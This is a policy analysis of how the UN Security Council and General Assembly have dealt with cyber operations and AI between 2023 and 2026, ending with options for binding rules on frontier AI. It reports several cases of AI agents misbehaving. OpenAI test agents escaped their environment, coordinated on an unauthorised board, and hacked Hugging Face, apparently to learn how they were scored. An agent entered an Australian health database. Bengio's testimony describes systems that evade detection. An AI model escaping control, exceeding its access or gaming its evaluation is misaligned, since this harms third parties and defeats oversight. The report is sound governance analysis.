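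Western support for a Council role therefore does not extend to Council legislation. Unlike resolution 1540, rules on cyber operations would have to cover what governments do themselves, and several permanent members have offensive cyber programmes. The five permanent members also disagree on what the rules should say, so they could not impose them on other states as they did with resolution 1540 in 2004.

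Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, made a fair point that moving the subject to the Council would exclude every state without a seat there from decisions. Non-members can speak in open debates, but they cannot vote. Brazil fears that a second forum would divert scarce diplomats and make agreement harder in the existing one.

### Does attribution rule the Council out?

Nebenzia's other argument is about attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack. He said that threats in cyberspace are hard to detect and that their source is even harder to find. He therefore thinks nobody can yet say with confidence which cases threaten international peace, and that until states solve this problem, Council meetings could become "another exchange of unsubstantiated allegations".

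It is difficult to establish who is behind a cyber operation. Attackers can route their traffic through other people's machines or leave false clues that point to another country. The evidence is often spread over several jurisdictions, and much of the infrastructure belongs to private companies. Even when investigators trace an operation to a particular computer, they may not learn who gave the order, and a government is responsible under international law only if the operation is clearly linked to it. AI could make attribution harder. Duguin warned the Council that groups were already experimenting with generative AI to automate parts of an attack, and that with enough automation somebody might set off an autonomous attack by accident.

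The Council can recognise a danger without attributing it to anyone, as it did with Ebola in 2014. When the facts are disputed, it can investigate, as Russia asked it to do in 2022 over the laboratories in Ukraine.

When the Council met on the explosions in Lebanon, two days after the second wave, Israel had not publicly taken responsibility, so by Russia's reasoning it was too early for a discussion. Yet Russia took part, according to Security Council Report, and encouraged Lebanon to use a UN directory of government contacts to clarify what had happened and avoid escalation. The directory works only if the other side answers, and Lebanon had little reason to expect an answer from Israel, with which it was exchanging fire across the border.

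Russia could reply that it accepts a role for the Council when there is a "real threat", as in Lebanon, but not in general debates. That position is coherent and close to Brazil's, but it depends on how serious the incident is, which leaves the attribution argument with little weight. A simpler explanation is that the accused was Israel in one case and Russia in the other. Two cases are too few to show whether Russia was acting on principle or in its own interest.

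Russia makes its own accusations without waiting for the problem to be solved. In April 2024 it wrote to the Secretary-General accusing other states, chiefly the United States, of more than 12 million cyberattacks on its election commission's website. In the June debate Nebenzia named organisations in London that he said were coordinating a disinformation war against Russia.

His complaint about the North Korea panel was stronger. He said the experts had asked Russia about attacks that only one government had attributed to North Korea, and that they had no precise data when Russia asked for it. If that is accurate, it is a good reason to demand better evidence from UN investigators, but Russia had already ended the panel.

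### What the Assembly produced

Avoiding the Council is only part of why Russia prefers the General Assembly, where it introduced the first resolution on the security of information technology in 1998. From 2004 the Assembly set up a series of expert groups, the first with members from 15 states and the last with 25. All five permanent members of the Council had seats.

In 2015 one of these groups agreed on 11 norms of responsible behaviour, which the Assembly later endorsed. Under these norms, states should not conduct or knowingly support operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law, or knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. They should also respond when a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack asks for help. The norms are voluntary, and no body decides whether a state has broken one.

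The next group failed to agree on a report in 2017. The following year the Assembly adopted two competing resolutions, an American one that created a sixth expert group and a Russian one that created a working group open to all member states. Both groups ran until 2021 and produced consensus reports. After that only the open format continued, in a second working group chaired by Singapore.

That group created the contact directory that Russia recommended to Lebanon. Governments name officials whom others can contact during a serious incident, in the hope that a quick question will prevent a mistaken reprisal. The directory opened in May 2024, and 121 states had named contacts by January 2026. Like the norms, it lets each government decide how much to disclose.

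States still disagree about whether to have a treaty on cyber operations. In 2023 Russia submitted the outline of a UN convention with a verification mechanism under UN auspices. Nebenzia said it would also regulate how governments publicly attribute attacks. Western governments think existing law and the norms are enough, and they have reason to be wary, because Russia's idea of "information security" covers what people publish as well as computer security. States have been able to agree on a treaty about crime. In October 2025, 72 states signed the new UN Convention against Cybercrime, which mainly covers police cooperation, not what armies and intelligence services do.

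### The Global Mechanism

Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, recounts that on 11 July 2025 the working group agreed by consensus to create a permanent successor, the first standing UN body on the subject. The Assembly endorsed the plan in resolution 80/16. Diplomats call the new body the Global Mechanism for short.

The General Assembly's process works in five-year cycles, each with two two-year phases and a review conference. Each year it holds a week-long plenary and a week of thematic meetings, with one group on threats to international peace and another on helping states build their defences. All decisions need consensus in the plenary, according to Global Partners Digital (2026), an advocacy organisation. The Security Council veto does not apply, but the consensus requirement gives Russia and the United States at least as much power to block a new rule.

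The Global Mechanism started slowly. At its organisational session on 30 and 31 March 2026, members elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, as chair for two years. Russia did not oppose her, but it objected to her being chosen beforehand by a silence procedure that it said nobody had authorised (Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026)). Iran and Russia then asked to change the provisional agenda to match the mandate exactly. The session ended without agreement on the agenda or on who would lead the thematic groups, and López promised informal consultations before the summer (Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*).

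The UN Global Mechanism held its first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July, where the old division over binding rules resurfaced. namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia stressed the need for legally binding agreements and a better contact directory. The European Union spoke of concrete action to strengthen security, according to EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026). UNODA's calendar scheduled the first thematic meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026.

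The Mechanism still has no way to deal with an attack in progress. It can improve the directory and refine the norms, but it meets for two weeks a year and has no investigators. As a modest step, Security Council Report proposes that members and UN officials use "any other business" to raise serious incidents, as happened with Georgia, including attacks on UN missions.

In 2026, the Council again came closest to a decision on digital threats through its work on counter-terrorism. On 11 September, 25 years after the attacks on New York and Washington, members met to discuss militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), they were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks that included a dispute over the wording on technology. The subject was terrorism in general,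 not a particular cyber incident.

### The small arms comparison

Security Council Report suggests that the Council could handle cyber threats as it came to handle small arms, such as rifles and pistols. A UN conference convened by the General Assembly set the general rules in July 2001, when it adopted a Programme of Action in which governments promised to regulate small arms, guard their stockpiles, and mark weapons so that investigators could trace them. The Council then dealt with the weapons in particular wars by imposing arms embargoes, appointing experts to find the supply routes, and sending peacekeepers to help disarm fighters in countries such as Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

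The Council held its first debate on small arms in 1999, two years before the 2001 UN conference on the subject, and had already been imposing arms embargoes. It issued six presidential statements by 2007, let the subject drop for several years, and adopted its first general resolution on small arms only in 2013, fourteen years after the first debate. At the same pace, counting from the Council's first formal debate on cybersecurity in 2021, a first resolution on cyber operations would come in 2035.

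Dividing the work between the General Assembly and the Security Council is still attractive, because it would answer Egypt's and Brazil's objections. The Assembly would keep writing the norms, and the Council would apply them where a cyber operation worsened a war, funded a banned weapons programme or endangered peacekeepers. Slovenia proposed one such step at the 2024 ransomware briefing, asking the Council to consider adding cybercriminals to its sanctions lists.

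The comparison between malware and small arms has two problems. First, a rifle has a serial number and customs officers can seize it at a border, but anyone can copy malware without moving a physical object. Second, the Council's small arms measures fall mostly on armed groups and weak states, while the governments accused of serious cyber operations include Russia, the United States and their allies. A permanent member can keep itself and its allies off any sanctions list.

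The Council had already begun to work in this way on North Korea. Its experts investigated some 60 suspected cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023 as breaches of sanctions that the Council had imposed for other reasons. This required a mandate that Russia was willing to renew, but no general resolution on cyber security.

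## Artificial intelligence in the Council, 2023–2026

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, less than eight months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. The United Kingdom, which held the presidency that month, chose the subject. Most later meetings came about the same way, so the Council's attention to AI has depended heavily on which country held the presidency.

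| Date | Meeting | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Formal, called by the United Kingdom | Opportunities and risks of AI for peace |
| 19 December 2023 | Arria-formula, Albania and the United Arab Emirates | AI, hate speech and disinformation |
| 21 October 2024 | Formal, Switzerland | Scientific developments and peace |
| 19 December 2024 | Formal, United States | AI |
| 4 April 2025 | Arria-formula, Greece with France, South Korea and others | Safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI |
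| 24 September 2025 | Open debate, South Korea | AI |
| 2 September 2026 | Informal interactive dialogue | Uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict |
| 23 September 2026 | Formal, France | Safety risks of frontier AI |
| 24 November 2026 | Open debate | Conflict resolution and rapid technological change |

The British, American, South Korean and French meetings all took place under "Maintenance of international peace and security", an agenda item broad enough for almost any subject, so no member had to win a vote to get AI discussed. The Council also never committed to discussing AI again.

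### The first meetings

In July 2023 speakers in the Council mostly weighed the rewards of AI against its risks, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI and mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model. He also wanted states to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, warned members against leaving AI development to companies alone.

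The permanent members already disagreed about the Council's role in governing AI. China's ambassador proposed five principles, which China Daily (2023) reported included putting ethics first, keeping the technology safe and controllable, and using it peacefully. China wanted the UN to coordinate the rules. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all. He thought experts needed to discuss it for several years in specialised forums, where they had already begun. The American delegate called for cooperation, particularly on the risks to human rights.

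Switzerland secured the Council's first agreed text on technology as such, the presidential statement of 21 October 2024. The Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, presided over a briefing on anticipating the effects of scientific developments on peace and security. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the meeting that the technological revolution empowers every sector and also brings new challenges to peace (Fu, 2024, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). In the statement, members made a general commitment to pay more attention to scientific developments relevant to the Council's mandate.

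The statement covers science as a whole and gives AI no special treatment. Members set no date for a report, created no advisory body and added no agenda item, so the next president remained free to ignore the subject. No government objected to the final wording, but it gives little idea of what Switzerland originally wanted, because the Council does not publish the drafts.

The United States made AI the main event of its Council presidency in December 2024. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the meeting on 19 December, according to the United Nations, and the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li briefed it. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Kariuki thanked the United States on Britain's behalf for its leadership on AI governance, including the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which it had sponsored in March 2024.

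China's complaint at this stage was about who wrote the rules. According to Zhang (2024), in *China's envoy*, Fu told the same meeting that AI was "not a cake for a small group of people" and that a few countries should not decide how to govern it. Fu also opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences", a phrase that fits the American export controls on advanced chips.

The informal meeting of April 2025 took place more than two months after Donald Trump returned to office. It drew so many speakers that the chair opened by asking for short speeches, because the session had to end at six o'clock, according to a United Nations transcript.

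### The American reversal

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the open debate of 24 September 2025, which Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described as the main event of his country's presidency. Guterres repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, spoke by video link. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) is an automatic transcript that includes his speech.

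Bengio said that on past trends some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to design AI that would reliably follow instructions. He worried about the concentration of power in a few companies or countries, malicious use, and loss of control, which he thought governments should plan for "even if their probability is small". Because states may not trust each other, he said, they need technology to verify agreements, as they do with nuclear weapons. The other expert, Yejin Choi of Stanford University, argued for smaller models that more countries could afford to build.

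In reply, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, listed concern about "so-called 'existential risks'" among the dangers to progress and told the Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". The two published versions of his speech differ on the next word. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* has him rejecting centralised control "in" global governance of AI, which would leave room for looser forms of governance. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* has centralised control "and" global governance. Kratsios removed the ambiguity in New Delhi in February 2026, when he said his government totally rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026).

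CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* calls the speech a sharper break than any of the administration's earlier actions. The administration had refused to sign a non-binding declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but its officials had not explicitly rejected global governance. The earlier American position was bipartisan, since the United States had endorsed AI principles drawn up at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2019, during Trump's first term.

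The other permanent members were less combative and fairly vague. France's delegate wanted AI to serve peace and the common good, and China's vice-minister urged states to reach a consensus on governance. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, said the only way forward was "resilience". Russia's delegate spoke about economic growth, lost jobs and the gap between rich and poor countries. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) had noted that members differed on what the Council should do about AI.

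Poland, which did not hold a Council seat, made the boldest proposal for the Council. Its president, Karol Nawrocki, said the Council could lead in writing rules on AI in armed conflict and in enforcing limits on its use against people. Lee called for new governance structures, according to the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*, but the debate produced none.

On 31 December 2025, the last day of its two-year Council term, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI with France, Denmark and Greece. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, the four recognised AI's potential to transform peace and security and the significant risks of using it irresponsibly. The wording is cautious, and France was the only permanent member to support it. Any group of members can publish a joint statement, so this one did not need the support of the other eleven members and has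 no standing as a Council text.

### Two incidents before the French meeting

France held the Council presidency in September 2026, when world leaders gathered for the annual General Assembly debate. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches there, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the first Council meeting to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control.

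Earlier meetings had discussed loss of control as a possibility, but by September 2026 there were actual cases. In July, AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing them and hacked into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

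The other case became public on the day of the meeting, when Australia's prime minister, who was in New York, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to June and reports that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

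Neither incident killed anyone or was nearly as grave as Article 39 usually requires, but the Australian one crossed a border and reached a government's systems. If a foreign intelligence service had done this, Australia could have complained to the Council of a cyber operation, and past cases suggest that it would have received a private discussion at best. Georgia waited more than four months for such a discussion after the far more damaging cyberattack of 2019.

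In both 2026 cases, investigators could tell which company's agents were responsible. Russia's main argument against discussing cyber operations in the Council, that attribution is difficult, therefore hardly applied. The failure in Australia was that nobody told the government for about three months.

France justified the meeting on other grounds, arguing that AI gives more people access to expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, and so falls within the Council's responsibilities. The argument is sound for biological and chemical weapons, since the Council declared their proliferation a threat to the peace in resolution 1540. But it gives the Council little reason to address loss of control, the meeting's new subject, because the agents in July were not acting for a human attacker and were not looking for weapons.

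### What Bengio and the companies asked for

Four people briefed the Council: Bengio, now co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. France had also invited the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot to make statements, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, but neither briefed the Council.

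Bengio's tone had changed in a year. "The dangers are real and imminent," he said, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He reported that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He also cited the companies' own admissions of catastrophic risk and called for a licensing system under which frontier AI developers would need official permission (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026).

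Amodei told members that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could keep it safe, monitor it and make it follow human intentions. He also said that "labs in San Francisco" could not make the most important decisions alone, much as Clark had argued in 2023. Their specific requests, taken mainly from Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), overlapped most on the reporting of incidents:

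| Request | Made by |
|---|---|
| Shared rules for reporting or disclosing AI incidents | All four |
| Common standards for testing what models can do and how dangerous they are | Altman, Amodei |
| Means for states to verify one another's commitments | Amodei |
| A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei |
| Licences for frontier AI | Bengio |
| Agreements that promote AI designed to be safe from the start | Bengio |
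| Secure channels for warnings about new vulnerabilities and threats | Altman |
| Compulsory sharing of full records of what agents did | Delangue |
| Wider use of open-source AI tools | Delangue |

The Australian breach is a good argument for the first of these, since a duty to report would have kept the government from going three months without knowing about it. Bengio also wanted a common definition of an incident. Without one, each company or government would decide what was worth reporting. The UN's directory of cyber contacts has the same weakness.

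Amodei presented the ban on AI-assisted biological weapons as a narrow agreement that every country could support. They probably could, because the Biological Weapons Convention and resolution 1540 already cover such work by governments and private groups, whatever the method. Existing law lacks verification, so Amodei's proposal for evaluating models and checking commitments was more valuable. It was also more difficult, since the Convention's parties have failed to agree on inspections since 2001.

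Delangue disagreed with the rest about what to fear. He warned against basing decisions on frightening stories and science-fiction images, and saw the biggest danger in "asymmetry", where attackers, a few companies or a few countries have powerful AI that others lack. His remedy of spreading open tools is hard to reconcile with Amodei's fear of misuse, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The disagreement also matches their businesses, since Hugging Face distributes open models while Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell access to closed ones.

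Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* reports that the developers urged the Council to establish international safety standards. In Xinhua's longer account, they asked for international cooperation without saying who should organise it. In both accounts, two leading American AI companies were asking for something President Trump had attacked the day before, when he told the General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme". He had earlier dismissed as a "hoax" the fears Amodei raised in an essay of 12 September, which asked companies to slow the improvement of their models.

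### What the permanent members answered

Each of the five permanent members spoke on 23 September, and their answers are easiest to judge beside what they had said before.

| Member | 2023 to 2025 | 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | The UN should coordinate the rules; a few countries should not set them | The UN should be the main channel for a global framework |
| France | Hosted the Paris summit and backed the four-member statement | States should write rules together within the UN and create a global governance mechanism |
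| Russia | Doubted that the Council should discuss AI; stressed the digital divide | Each state should decide on controls at national level |
| United Kingdom | Stressed opportunities in 2024 and resilience in 2025 | Governments must regulate before they can enjoy the benefits |
| United States | Led UN work on AI until 2024; rejected global governance in 2025 | Dialogue must not turn into global governance |

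Kratsios, again speaking for the United States, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation quotes him. He also said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summed up the meeting as the United States rejecting international controls while China called for shared governance.

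American opposition to international AI governance is narrower than it sounds. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but open to working with other countries on certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). During the week of the Council meeting, the United States and China reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. Washington was thus willing to make commitments to its main rival on the subject that all four briefers had raised, provided that no international body oversaw them.

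Fu Cong presented China as the defender of the UN. According to a separate Xinhua report on his speech, he supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI, with a stronger voice for developing countries, and hoped for an early global framework with broad agreement. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to address AI risks, and for action against terrorists and criminal gangs who misuse AI. He asked states to be prudent with military AI and to leave the final decision to humans.

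Much of the speech was about access. Fu condemned exclusive "small circles" in technology and pressure on countries to take sides, and defended each state's right to choose its own AI products. This repeated the complaint of December 2024, and the United States would be unlikely to accept a global framework that settled the question of access in China's favour. Governance through the UN also does not have to mean governance through the Council, where the developing countries Fu wants to strengthen hold few seats and no vetoes. That summer, China Daily (2026) quoted him as promising to consult others on "the broad platform of the United Nations". He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai initiated by China.

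China has been less forthcoming about limits on its own developers. Shortly before the Assembly opened, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Roytburg reports that neither China nor the United States supported the call.

Russia's deputy ambassador said that the first step in reducing the risks was to keep AI under human control. He said each state should decide for itself what that control consists of, and that dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Requiring consensus would give Russia a veto in any forum, and keeping dialogue intergovernmental would leave companies like those at the table without a formal role. Xinhua does not report Russia repeating its 2023 argument that the Council was the wrong place for the subject. But if each government defines human control for itself, an international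 body has nothing to enforce, so the practical result is much the same as in 2023.

France's Barrot went furthest, saying that AI should not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global governance mechanism. Britain's foreign secretary wanted governments to make AI safe and AI companies transparent, and to prepare better for accidents. He said people would get the great benefits of AI only once it was regulated. This was a considerable shift from Lammy, who had called for "resilience", asking countries to withstand whatever came, and had said little about the developers.

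Even so, neither France nor Britain is reported to have asked for a Council resolution. Barrot's rules "within the UN" could come from the General Assembly, where neither country would face a veto.

### Terrorism, and the debate of November 2026

Terrorist misuse is the one AI risk that all five permanent members have an obvious common interest in preventing, and the Council had already taken it up at its counter-terrorism meeting on 11 September 2026. One of the briefers' main subjects was militants' use of AI to recruit followers and plan attacks. Global Issues reported that members were "set to adopt" a presidential statement at the meeting, after tense talks over references to specific groups and new language on technology. The statement would not be binding, but the dispute suggests that members find it hard to agree on even a few lines about technology when the subject is terrorism,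 which none of them defends.

The Council returned to technology more broadly on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Guterres told members that "killer robots must have no place in our future", Global Issues reported. He said that integrating AI into nuclear command systems would be a recipe for catastrophe, and that current wars had become testing grounds for AI-enabled targeting, which armed groups as well as states could now use. He also warned that falsehoods spread by AI make peace talks harder, because the parties need to agree on the facts before they can agree on peace.

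On frontier AI, the UN Secretary-General asked for common baselines, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and a multilateral framework for managing them with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Al Jazeera reported that he had asked governments the day before to develop such a framework within a year. He wanted AI companies to be held to account as states hold the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants to account.

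For most of this, Secretary-General António Guterres directed the Council to the scientific panel and to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to all states. The General Assembly created both. His calls for a deadline have also had discouraging results. In 2023 and again in 2025 he told the Council that states should conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but in November 2026 he was still asking them to start negotiations.

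No member appears to have tabled a draft resolution on AI between 2023 and 2026. The NYU Center on International Cooperation reviewed the Council's record in autumn 2026 and listed repeated debates, statements and warnings, but no resolution. Any draft that reached a vote would be on the public record, and one that forced the United States to use or threaten its veto would have been widely reported. Governments may have shown each other drafts in private. If so, the prospect of a veto kept those drafts from being tabled, which is how the "pocket veto" usually works.

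### "Aware but unwired"

The Center's study, subtitled *Aware but Unwired*, argues that the Council knows about the risks of AI but is not equipped to deal with them. The Council's founders designed it for identifiable actors, attributable conduct, and threats its members would recognise. AI often involves private companies, systems whose workings outsiders cannot easily observe, and digital networks that obscure who did what. The rest of the UN has been creating panels and reporting processes on AI, but the Council has no systematic way of using them.

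The Center lists five gaps:

1. The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI.
2. It does not consistently consider AI in its work on particular countries.
3. Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish responsibility where AI is involved.
4. Its members have hardly worked out when AI amounts to a threat to the peace under Article 39.
5. It has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions.

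The Council lacks expertise on AI, but this is easy to fix. Each president has chosen experts for a single meeting, and they have ranged from Choi, who wants smaller models, to Altman, whose company sells some of the largest. The scientific panel could now brief the Council regularly, and no permanent member could veto the invitation. It published an analysis of the Hugging Face attack just as the Assembly opened.

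Work on individual countries is harder, because the investigators who might trace AI in a particular war or weapons programme are mostly panels of experts, whose renewal can be vetoed. Russia has already vetoed the renewal of the panel on North Korea, which had examined digital matters in more depth than any other. Better technical training would not have prevented the veto.

The third gap matters more for war than for frontier AI safety. When a drone chooses a target in a city where two armies are fighting, it may be impossible to say whether an officer, a programmer or a fault was responsible. Responsibility was clearer in the incidents behind the French meeting, because OpenAI's agents left traces and the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack in the month it happened.

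More legal work on Article 39 would help governments argue their case but would not decide the outcome. The Council determined that the Ebola outbreak was a threat to the peace once enough members wanted to, although there was no settled doctrine on epidemics. On AI, France has offered a theory of the Council's responsibilities, and the United States has rejected that theory's conclusion.

The Center considers the fifth gap the least contentious, and it is probably the one governments will work on. The informal dialogue of 2 September 2026 was about such practical uses. These uses would not make frontier models safer, but they could improve the Council's existing work, particularly on sanctions, where investigators have long lists of ships and companies to check.

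The Center thinks a dedicated body or agenda item would need more agreement among the permanent members than exists today. It recommends adapting existing tools: recurring briefings, AI in the analysis of country situations, and a clearer approach to Article 39. The Center is too pessimistic about the agenda item, which nine members could add without facing a veto, as the votes on North Korea showed. A new body is more doubtful. In 1959 the Council treated the creation of a subcommittee on Laos as procedural, so the Soviet Union's opposing vote did not block it. But governments have rarely tried this since, and any member opposed to a new committee could obstruct it if it worked by consensus.

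The Center also argues that the debates have value in themselves, because states that keep repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control", in the Council and elsewhere, may gradually create customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because they follow them and accept them as law. The argument has some merit for nuclear weapons, since President Biden and President Xi Jinping went beyond speeches in November 2024 and agreed that humans should control any decision to use them. On frontier AI, the speeches conflict. Kratsios has objected at every opportunity, and a state that keeps objecting while a custom forms can usually avoid being bound by it.

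The word "unwired" is misleading in one respect. Most of the Center's examples concern the Council's design, but the Center also concludes that the Council mostly has the machinery and lacks "the political will to retool it". The record supports that conclusion. The Council had no special machinery for private trafficking in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons until it adopted resolution 1540, which created a committee. The permanent members could create one for AI at any meeting if they agreed on what they wanted.

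## Options for binding action on frontier AI

No government appears to have written a Council text that would bind states on frontier AI. Morocco came closest in the open debate of September 2025, when it suggested the Council consider an approach like resolution 1540 for AI capabilities in the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors. Security Council Report records the suggestion in a footnote to its technology study. Most other ideas for binding action come from researchers, company heads or the Council's past action on weapons.

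### A resolution 1540 for AI

All five permanent members voted for resolution 1540. In the 2025 debate, China asked the Council to give due priority to the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks. A resolution on such misuse therefore has a better chance of adoption than most binding texts on AI.

It is hard to decide what such a resolution should forbid. Nobody outside a government has a lawful use for a nerve-agent shell, so resolution 1540 could ban possession. A capable AI model has millions of lawful users, and a ban has to concern what people do with the model or how they guard it. If the drafters kept the older definition of a non-state actor, the text might contain three clauses:

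- An attack clause. States make it a crime for a non-state actor to use an AI model in an attack with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to disable critical infrastructure. The crime covers attempts, accomplices and financing.
- A custody clause. States require whoever holds the weights of a frontier model to guard them and report a theft within three days, and they make it a crime for a non-state actor to steal weights or trade in stolen ones. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.
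- A developer clause. States require every frontier developer on their territory to test its models and to report serious incidents, both to its own government and to any other state affected.

| Case | Attack clause | Custody clause | Developer clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist group uses a model to design a pathogen | Applies, though resolution 1540 already covers the attempt | Applies only if the group has a stolen copy | Makes the developer test for this use |
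| Thieves copy a company's model and sell it abroad | Applies only if they are helping with an attack | Applies to the thieves, the buyers and the company's security | Applies if a theft counts as an incident |
| A licensed company's agents break into a foreign government's database on their own | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |

In the terrorist case, the attack clause mostly repeats existing law. Resolution 1540 bans attempts to make a biological weapon, whatever tools the group uses, and resolution 1373 requires states to treat terrorist acts as serious crimes. The clause would add something against criminals who use AI to shut down a power grid for money, since they may be neither terrorists nor weapons traffickers. None of the clauses would stop the terrorist group from downloading a model whose developer has published the weights.

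In the theft case, stealing the weights could be a crime under the resolution if a criminal gang did it but not if a foreign intelligence service did, because only the gang is a non-state actor. The company's duty to guard the weights applies either way, because it does not depend on the definition of a non-state actor, and neither do the export controls in resolution 1540. However, customs officers can find a stolen centrifuge in a ship's hold, while police who seize one copy of a stolen model cannot know whether others exist.

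The definition of a non-state actor borrowed from resolution 1540 might not cover licensed AI companies. It includes only a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. If a government licensed frontier developers, as Bengio urged in September 2026, a licensed developer could argue that it trains its models under lawful authority, much like a contractor that builds warheads for a government. If that argument were accepted, the resolution would not apply to the company.

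A government could answer that a licence is only a permission, since a licensed driver does not drive on the state's behalf. This is the more natural reading, and it makes the company a non-state actor. The attack clause would still not cover the company, because it forbids only attacks, and a company that trains a model to sell it is not planning one. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were not carrying out anyone's plan to attack it. Only the developer clause covers a case like this, because it drops the term "non-state actor" and sets out what states must demand of every developer.

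The attack clause would not harm any permanent member's interests. The custody clause would be a problem for China, because the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their main models. The clause would outlaw this practice if publication counts as a failure to guard the weights, but otherwise the terrorist group could still download a model. The developer clause would affect the United States most, since OpenAI and Anthropic are American. The US delegate has also twice warned the Council against global governance of AI, so an American veto would be very likely.

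If the Council could not agree on any of this, resolutions 1373 and 1540 would still apply to terrorists who use AI. If it did adopt the clauses, they would have no end date, so they would stay in force during a later deadlock. But the committee overseeing them might not do much. The 1540 Committee has had no chair since January 2026, although no member opposes resolution 1540.

### A treaty agency that reports to the Council

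States could instead sign a treaty on frontier AI and create an agency to check compliance. Its board would decide without a veto and report violations to the Council, as the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does. In 2023, Guterres named the IAEA as one possible model.

One of the more detailed recent draft agreements comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model, track advanced chips, and check how their owners use them. Scher and colleagues assume that the parties do not trust one another, and they acknowledge that the political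 will does not yet exist.

A treaty limiting frontier AI would oblige its members to declare large data centres, admit inspectors, and either keep training runs below an agreed size or subject them to agreed safety tests. The United States and China would give up most, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese and inspectors would see their most valuable technology. The declarations would also identify targets for an attack, as Soviet leaders feared in 1946 about disclosing their atomic plants. France and the United Kingdom would give up less because their AI industries are smaller.

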